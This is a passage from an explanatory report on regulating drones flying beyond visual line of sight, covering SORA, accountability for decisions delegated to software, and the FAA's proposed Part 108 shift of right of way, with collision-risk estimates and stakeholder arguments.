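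SORA's advantage is that it sets stricter requirements where there is more traffic. Its weakness is that the air risk class describes average traffic and not the particular aircraft a drone might hit. If half of the aircraft in a rural area broadcast their positions, a simple receiver could detect the required half and still miss every glider that does not broadcast. The operator would need to find out from another source that a gliding club flies nearby.

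### Britain and Australia

Britain introduced its own version of SORA in 2025. Its Civil Aviation Authority has also made use of airspace that crewed aircraft avoid anyway, such as the air just above railways and power lines or next to tall buildings. A drone inspecting a power line from a few metres away needs less protection from traffic, although it may still meet a police or ambulance helicopter. According to Aviation Today, the British and American authorities both approached artificial intelligence in 2020 by constraining the software so that one error could not lead to a catastrophe.

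Australian law explicitly prohibits releasing an autonomous aircraft without approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) noted in *Trust & Safety* that the regulations contained no further requirements for such aircraft. In practice, CASA applied its rules for remotely piloted aircraft to all unmanned aircraft, from those steered by hobbyists to those whose software made every decision. It had also adopted the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

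Devitt and colleagues thought Australia would need graduated rules, because an aircraft without a human in the loop raises different questions about communication and about seeing other traffic. The existing system is flexible, since an operator can do almost anything after showing that it does not endanger other aircraft. But approvals can take a long time, especially when operators rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce a risk and cannot explain how the AI works or provide evidence that it works.

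### Large uncrewed aircraft

Companies that want to fly large aircraft without a pilot on board are taking different approaches. Reliable Robotics is automating an existing cargo aeroplane, the Cessna Caravan, which a remote pilot would supervise. In 2023 the FAA accepted its certification plan, which sets out the evidence the company will produce. Accepting the plan does not approve the aircraft. Merlin is starting with automation that flies alongside a pilot on board and hopes to reduce the crew later. Wisk intends to carry passengers with no pilot on board from the start.

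All three plans keep a human supervisor, at least at first. This avoids the hardest legal question but does not make up for sensors that detect traffic late.

The rules for these aircraft are incomplete, since the FAA's guidance on approving ACAS Xu and the international standard for machine-learned software are unfinished.

The 2013 roadmap set out three steps towards full approval. Existing designs would first fly under strict limits to gain experience. The FAA would then write standards for particular uses, and finally certify aircraft for repeated access to ordinary airspace. Most of the flights authorities have allowed so far, including those at Cherry Point and the Predator B's in North Dakota, belong to the first step.

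### Who answers for a delegated decision?

The FAA's framework divides responsibility in the traditional way. The manufacturer must design systems that do what they are intended to do, the pilot must conduct the flight safely in the actual conditions, and an operator such as an airline must support the pilot. The FAA adds that somebody must take responsibility for the whole system, including any ground stations and outside services it depends on. A company that modifies the system can take over the manufacturer's responsibility.

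Blanks and colleagues would keep the operator accountable for decisions it delegates to software and require the manufacturer to define the limits of what the software can do. They want industry standards to set the boundary between the two companies' responsibilities. They also recommend a common way of adding up all the risks that automation removes or introduces.

Suppose a delivery drone collides with a glider. These principles suggest roughly the following answers:

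| What went wrong | Who would answer |
|---|---|
| The detector did not reach the range stated in its manual | The manufacturer |
| The drone flew in haze, although the manual required clear air | The operator |
| Data from an outside company's radar stopped, and the drone had no fallback | Whoever took responsibility for the whole system |
| The remote pilot ignored a warning about gliders | The remote pilot and the operator |
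| Everything worked as specified, but the detector missed the glider | Probably the operator |

The last case will not be unusual, because a system can meet ASTM's limit for aircraft that do not broadcast and still fail to prevent three in ten near mid-air collisions with them. Nobody has broken a rule when one of these near collisions occurs. Holding the operator accountable makes sense because the operator decides where and how often to fly, and therefore how many gliders its drones will meet. But the operator cannot improve the detector, and it can judge the risk only if the manufacturer discloses how often the detector misses aircraft that do not broadcast.

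Correcting a mistake may also take longer than it does with pilots. After a near miss, an airline can give all its crews a new instruction the same day. An operator whose aircraft make their own decisions may have to wait for the manufacturer to change the software and show that the new version is safe. Blanks and colleagues ask how a manufacturer could deliver such a change quickly, but do not answer. In the meantime, the operator can close the route or ground the fleet if it still has the authority and information to do so.

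## Should aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones?

In August 2025 the FAA proposed that most crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones flying beyond visual line of sight. Pilots can seldom see a small drone in time to give way. The change would make the drone's task much easier, but nobody would be able to reliably prevent some of the collisions. The final rule was still under White House review on 8 December 2026, a day after Congress's deadline.

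### What Part 108 would allow

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (7 August 2025) proposes general rules, known as Part 108, to replace many of the present waivers and exemptions. The rules would cover work such as parcel delivery, farming and surveying. Drones would fly at or below 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg) loaded, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. They could fly at up to 87 knots, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

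Under Part 108, operators with small fleets and lower risks would need a permit. Those with larger fleets, or heavier or faster drones, would need an operating certificate, which the FAA would issue only after a thorough review. A certified operator would have an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators to oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence, whereas the person watching a drone must now be a qualified pilot. The drones would detect and avoid "other cooperating aircraft" automatically, so it would become routine for software to take over one of the reserved decisions.

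These drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate either. Manufacturers would test them against industry standards, so the evidence that a drone can avoid traffic would be only as good as those standards.

### Who would have to give way

Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in much of the airspace below 400 feet. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a later notice on the same proposal, lists four cases in which the drone must still yield. It also specifies where drones must be able to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The table combines these exceptions and detection requirements.

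| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position | The drone | Yes |
| Does not broadcast, in Class B or C airspace (around busier airports) | The drone | Yes |
| Does not broadcast, over the most densely populated areas | The drone | Yes |
| Does not broadcast, taking off or landing at any other airport or heliport | The drone | No |
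| Does not broadcast, anywhere else | The crewed aircraft | No |

The most densely populated areas, called Category 5, are those within half a mile of a population map cell that contains at least 2,500 people.

The fourth row is odd because the drone would have to give way to an aircraft that it isn't required to be able to detect. An operator could deal with this by routing its drones well away from small airfields, and the proposal forbids drones from interfering with traffic patterns there. But a glider that runs out of height may approach its airfield from an unusual direction. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) adds that many of the airports that light aircraft use most are outside Class B and C airspace.

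The proposal also defines "shielded areas", where the FAA does not expect crewed aircraft. AOPA reads it as giving drones complete right of way there. NAAA, which represents crop-spraying pilots, also says in its summary that drones would not have to yield to broadcasting aircraft in these areas. A helicopter crew inspecting a power line could then have to give way to a drone even with the helicopter's transmitter working.

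The drafting also causes some confusion. AOPA points out that the amended general right-of-way rule includes exceptions for Class B and C airspace and for densely populated areas, but the matching section of Part 108 does not.

### One encounter under both rules

Suppose a vintage aeroplane without ADS-B is flying at 300 feet and 100 knots over farmland with no airport nearby. A delivery drone is flying straight towards it at 60 knots, so they are closing at 160 knots.

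Under the current rule, the drone must give way. If it needs 45 seconds to track the aeroplane, judge the threat and get clear, it has to detect the aeroplane two nautical miles away. A camera with a reliable range of 700 metres would give it only 8.5 seconds. The operator would therefore need a much faster manoeuvre, a better sensor or a route with less air traffic, and would have to satisfy the FAA that the change was sufficient before getting a waiver.

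Under the proposed rule, the drone may hold its course and the aeroplane's pilot must give way. The pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to react, which means seeing the drone at least 3,375 feet away. For two aircraft closing at a constant speed v in perfectly clear air, Andrews's model of visual search gives the chance that the pilot has seen the drone by the time it is at distance r:

P = 1 − exp(−βA / vr)

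If the drone presents three square feet to the pilot, who has had no warning of it, then:

βA / vr = (17,000 × 3) / (270 × 3,375) = 0.056

The chance is about 5%. This is only a rough estimate, because Andrews fitted the model to sightings of a much larger aircraft. But it is consistent with a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that AOPA cites. The study modelled crewed aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports, and estimated the probability of detecting the kind of drone many hobbyists fly at well under 10%.

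With Andrews's value of β for pilots who have a traffic display, the chance rises from 5% to 37%. However, the proposal prohibits drones from broadcasting through ADS-B, so the display would not show this drone. DLA Piper (2025) reports that pilot associations, balloon operators and agricultural groups objected to the prohibition. The drone would have to carry anti-collision lights and transmit an identification signal called Remote ID, but neither is equivalent to a cockpit alert.

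If the aeroplane had a working ADS-B transmitter and everything else were the same, the drone would have to give way and could normally receive the broadcast from many miles away. But if the transmitter failed without warning, the pilot would lose both the right of way and the drone's protection without knowing it.

### What the change does to the safety case

A drone that has to avoid only broadcasting aircraft needs a receiver and software to choose its manoeuvres. Its safety case must show that the pilot of a glider that isn't broadcasting will see the drone and avoid it, instead of showing that the drone's camera can find the glider against a hillside. The experiments on lookout are strong evidence against the claim that the pilot will do this.

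The earlier example of a million simulated encounters gives an idea of the size of the effect. Without avoidance, there were 9,000 near mid-air collisions with broadcasting aircraft and 1,000 with non-broadcasting aircraft. Suppose that the drone prevents 90% of those with broadcasting aircraft. Of those with non-broadcasting aircraft, suppose that a drone with suitable sensors prevents 70%, as ASTM requires, and that pilots of crewed aircraft who have to give way prevent 5%.

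| Case | Broadcasting | Not broadcasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone detects both kinds of aircraft | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| The drone detects only broadcasting aircraft | 900 | 950 | 1,850 |
| The same, after half of the other aircraft start broadcasting | 950 | 475 | 1,425 |
| The drone detects both kinds, and half of the others start broadcasting | 950 | 150 | 1,100 |

If a drone had only a receiver, aircraft that do not broadcast would account for a tenth of the original danger and more than half of the remaining danger. Losing the right of way might persuade the owners of these aircraft to buy transmitters, which would protect them better than most camera systems could. But on these figures, about three quarters of the owners would have to buy transmitters before a drone with only a receiver was as safe as one that also had sensors.

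The real numbers could be quite different. Nobody has shown that 5% is right for every kind of drone, and a 1,320-pound drone would be much easier to see. Operators could also fit sensors the rule did not require.

### The drone operators' case

Many drone operators supported the shift in right of way, according to Ambrose in *Rulemaking Watch*. Their best argument is that small drones may have no affordable way to meet a duty to detect every aircraft. Some commenters on the proposal told the FAA that the necessary equipment was prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. ViSafe's poor results with aircraft seen against the ground partly support this.

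A position broadcast, by contrast, works even when the aircraft is in haze or in front of a hillside. Some commenters thought that requiring low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast was the only viable way to reduce the risk of collisions. If an inexpensive device on each aeroplane can protect it from every drone in the area, it seems wasteful to fit every drone with a sensor that works less well.

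Delay also has drawbacks. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry association AUVSI, argues that the present "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" has limited the scale of useful operations. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, thinks Part 108 could transform emergency response and infrastructure inspection as well as logistics. Many critics of the right-of-way change also want general rules. AOPA does, and *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (2025), by the business aviation group NBAA, called the proposal "long overdue".

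The FAA says it treats Class B and C airspace differently because most low-flying crewed aircraft near airports are found there. If encounters elsewhere are rare enough, even a poor chance of avoiding a collision in each one might be acceptable, but people who fly at low altitude dispute how rare those encounters are.

The drone industry objects to parts of the proposal. FLYING reports complaints about prescriptive design rules and security checks on too many staff. Manufacturers and public safety agencies also told the FAA that its country-of-origin requirement would exclude the vast majority of drones in use, according to DLA Piper.

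### The case for crewed aircraft

AOPA's main objection is that right of way has long depended on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre, while the proposal would make it depend on equipment. Many drones can stop and hover, or change direction far more sharply than an aeroplane. A balloon, for example, has priority today because its pilot can hardly steer it, but under the proposal a balloon that was not broadcasting would have to give way to a drone unless an exception applied. Balloons often land in fields, where the exception for airports would not apply.

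AOPA also thinks it is wrong to give an aircraft with nobody on board priority over one carrying people. It would allow a few exceptions, such as for a drone hovering close to a structure to inspect it.

Helicopter and agricultural operators dispute that drones would meet little crewed traffic. In AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*, a coalition of aviation groups lists power-line work, medical transport and firefighting among the flights that helicopters routinely make below 400 feet. Some crewed aircraft work within 50 feet of structures. Crop-spraying pilots already watch for wires and buildings, and would have to search for drones at the same time. NAAA's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) said that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft", although the association welcomed the compulsory lights, which it had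 wanted for 12 years.

In its joint statement, the coalition asks for crewed aircraft to always have the right of way and for drones to carry technology that lets them avoid crewed aircraft. According to *Part 108*, from the helicopter industry association VAI, the coalition also wants specific ways to enforce the 400-foot ceiling. That request is sensible, because a helicopter pilot who stays at 600 feet to keep clear of drones is relying on every drone operator to respect the limit.

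AOPA argues that drone operators, as the newcomers, should pay. Owners of crewed aircraft have had to buy expensive equipment for decades. They also pay fees and taxes into the fund that supports the US aviation system, while drone operators have not had to contribute to it. This argument is about fairness and does not settle which equipment would prevent more collisions.

Some of AOPA's evidence also makes its preferred solution look difficult. On 1 October 2025 two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones flew into a construction crane in quick succession, which AOPA presented as a lesson in the problems of relying on technology for awareness. Because the drones hit a crane rather than an aircraft, the crashes reveal little about how well they avoid traffic. But if onboard sensors are as unreliable as AOPA suggests, requiring them everywhere would not be enough to protect light aircraft, and operators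 would also have to keep drones out of places where those aircraft fly.

Pilots have a stronger argument when they object to a duty they cannot carry out. A right-of-way rule prevents collisions only if whoever must give way can find the other aircraft. Small drones often can't, but at 160 knots a pilot who has not been alerted to a drone will almost always miss it. The drone operator also has other options, such as using ground radar or choosing a different route.

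### Making every aircraft detectable

Both sides want more crewed aircraft to transmit a signal that other aircraft can detect, which is called electronic conspicuity. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed flights below 500 feet, but did not propose this because of the cost and burden. It would instead let pilots keep their right of way if they use an approved alternative to ADS-B, which might be cheaper and portable.

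The US Department of Transportation's *Electronic Conspicuity White Paper* (2025) argues that a serious collision between a drone and a crewed aircraft is inevitable unless somebody keeps them apart. AOPA supports electronic conspicuity devices as an aid to safety, but not as the basis for deciding who gives way. It warns that ADS-B equipment sometimes fails, and that hills and obstacles can block signals between low-flying aircraft and ground stations. Losing contact with ground stations matters less for a drone that receives the signal directly from the other aircraft, though a ridge between the two would still block it.

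The proposal attracted about 3,100 comments, and more than half discussed right of way. In January 2026 the FAA held two listening sessions with the drone industry, and then reopened the comment period for 14 days from 28 January. It asked seven questions, including these:

- Which alternatives to ADS-B are available now, and how soon could others reach the US market?
- Should they meet the same performance requirements as ADS-B, or an existing RTCA standard?
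- Can they keep the user anonymous?
- What would be the disadvantages of requiring a light or sound that tells the pilot when the device has stopped working?

The last of these matters most if right of way will depend on the device, because a pilot who saw a failure light could at least climb above 400 feet or leave the area. All seven questions are about equipment for crewed aircraft, and none is about how a drone could detect an aircraft that lacks it. The FAA said it would also consider the earlier comments, so the questions do not show what it has decided.

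Even with a perfect device, pilots would have trouble knowing which aircraft must give way. Small drones under the older Part 107 would still have to yield to everyone, and a pilot could hardly tell from the air which rule a drone was flying under. The pilot would also need to know the population category of the ground below. AOPA questions why the number of people on the ground should affect which aircraft gives way. Population density affects how much harm falling debris could do, so drones should avoid collisions more reliably over cities, but this does not explain why pilots should have to protect themselves over farmland.

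The *A54 Final Report* (2021), from university research on right of way, proposes another approach, in which people could reserve airspace to keep drones apart from crewed aircraft that do not broadcast. A gliding club, for example, might reserve the area around its field for a competition. This would work well for planned activities, but not for a pilot who takes off alone on impulse, without a set destination.

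In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Transforming Aviation*, a report on how drones will communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. The FAA's proposal would require drones to detect other aircraft, but GAO found that the FAA had not identified further steps towards two-way communication. GAO recommended specific actions, with technical milestones and clear roles for federal agencies and others. The Department of Transportation agreed.

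Two-way communication would let a drone and a helicopter agree on which way each will turn, as compatible collision-avoidance systems already do. The helicopter's pilot could also learn that the drone has detected the helicopter, which an ordinary broadcast does not show. But two-way communication would not help a glider without radio equipment.

### Planning routes apart or avoiding in flight

The proposal relies largely on planning to keep drones away from each other. Companies called automated data service providers would compare operators' planned flights and separate any that conflict, which is called strategic deconfliction. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes a second service, conformance monitoring, which checks whether drones are following their plans. A companion set of rules, Part 146, would govern the providers, and an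 operator could act as its own provider.

Suppose two drone routes cross at the same height, and each drone may reach the crossing up to 15 seconds early or late. The planner has to schedule them at least 30 seconds apart, plus a margin. With a 10-second margin, 90 drones an hour can use the crossing. More could use it if they adjusted their paths in flight, but every close crossing would then depend on their sensors or on a working data link. Planning is therefore the safer way to separate drones on regular routes, as long as they keep to their schedules.

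It works much less well for crewed aircraft, because most light aircraft pilots flying by eye do not give a drone company a precise route and time. An ambulance helicopter may take off within minutes of a call and land beside a road. The FAA's fact sheet suggests that the providers could help separate drones from crewed aircraft as well. But the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents many owners of home-built and vintage aircraft, reads the proposal to mean that the service would separate drones only from other drones, according to General Aviation News' *Proposed rules would give drones right of way under 400 feet AGL* (2025).

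Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that the delivery company Wing and the manufacturer Robinson Helicopter disagree about how much to rely on strategic deconfliction, which separates flights by planning them in advance, and how much on dynamic deconfliction, in which aircraft change their paths as the traffic develops. A plan can keep a hundred delivery drones apart without any of them having to manoeuvre, but only detection in flight can deal with an aircraft that is missing from the plan.

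### The rule in December 2026

The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months late. Congress had given it 16 months from publication to issue a final rule, which made the deadline 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final text went on 10 July to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

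The FAA missed the deadline for the rule, which was still under review on the morning of 8 December, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). AUVSI called for immediate publication of Parts 108 and 146 because operators had planned around the timetable, and it wanted clear arrangements for companies that already hold waivers. AOPA had asked the FAA to publish a revised proposal for comment first, which would take longer but would let pilots respond to any new right-of-way rule before it became law.

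The FAA has not said publicly whether the final rule keeps the proposed change. Until a new rule takes effect, a delivery drone over farmland must still give way to a vintage aeroplane that does not broadcast its position.
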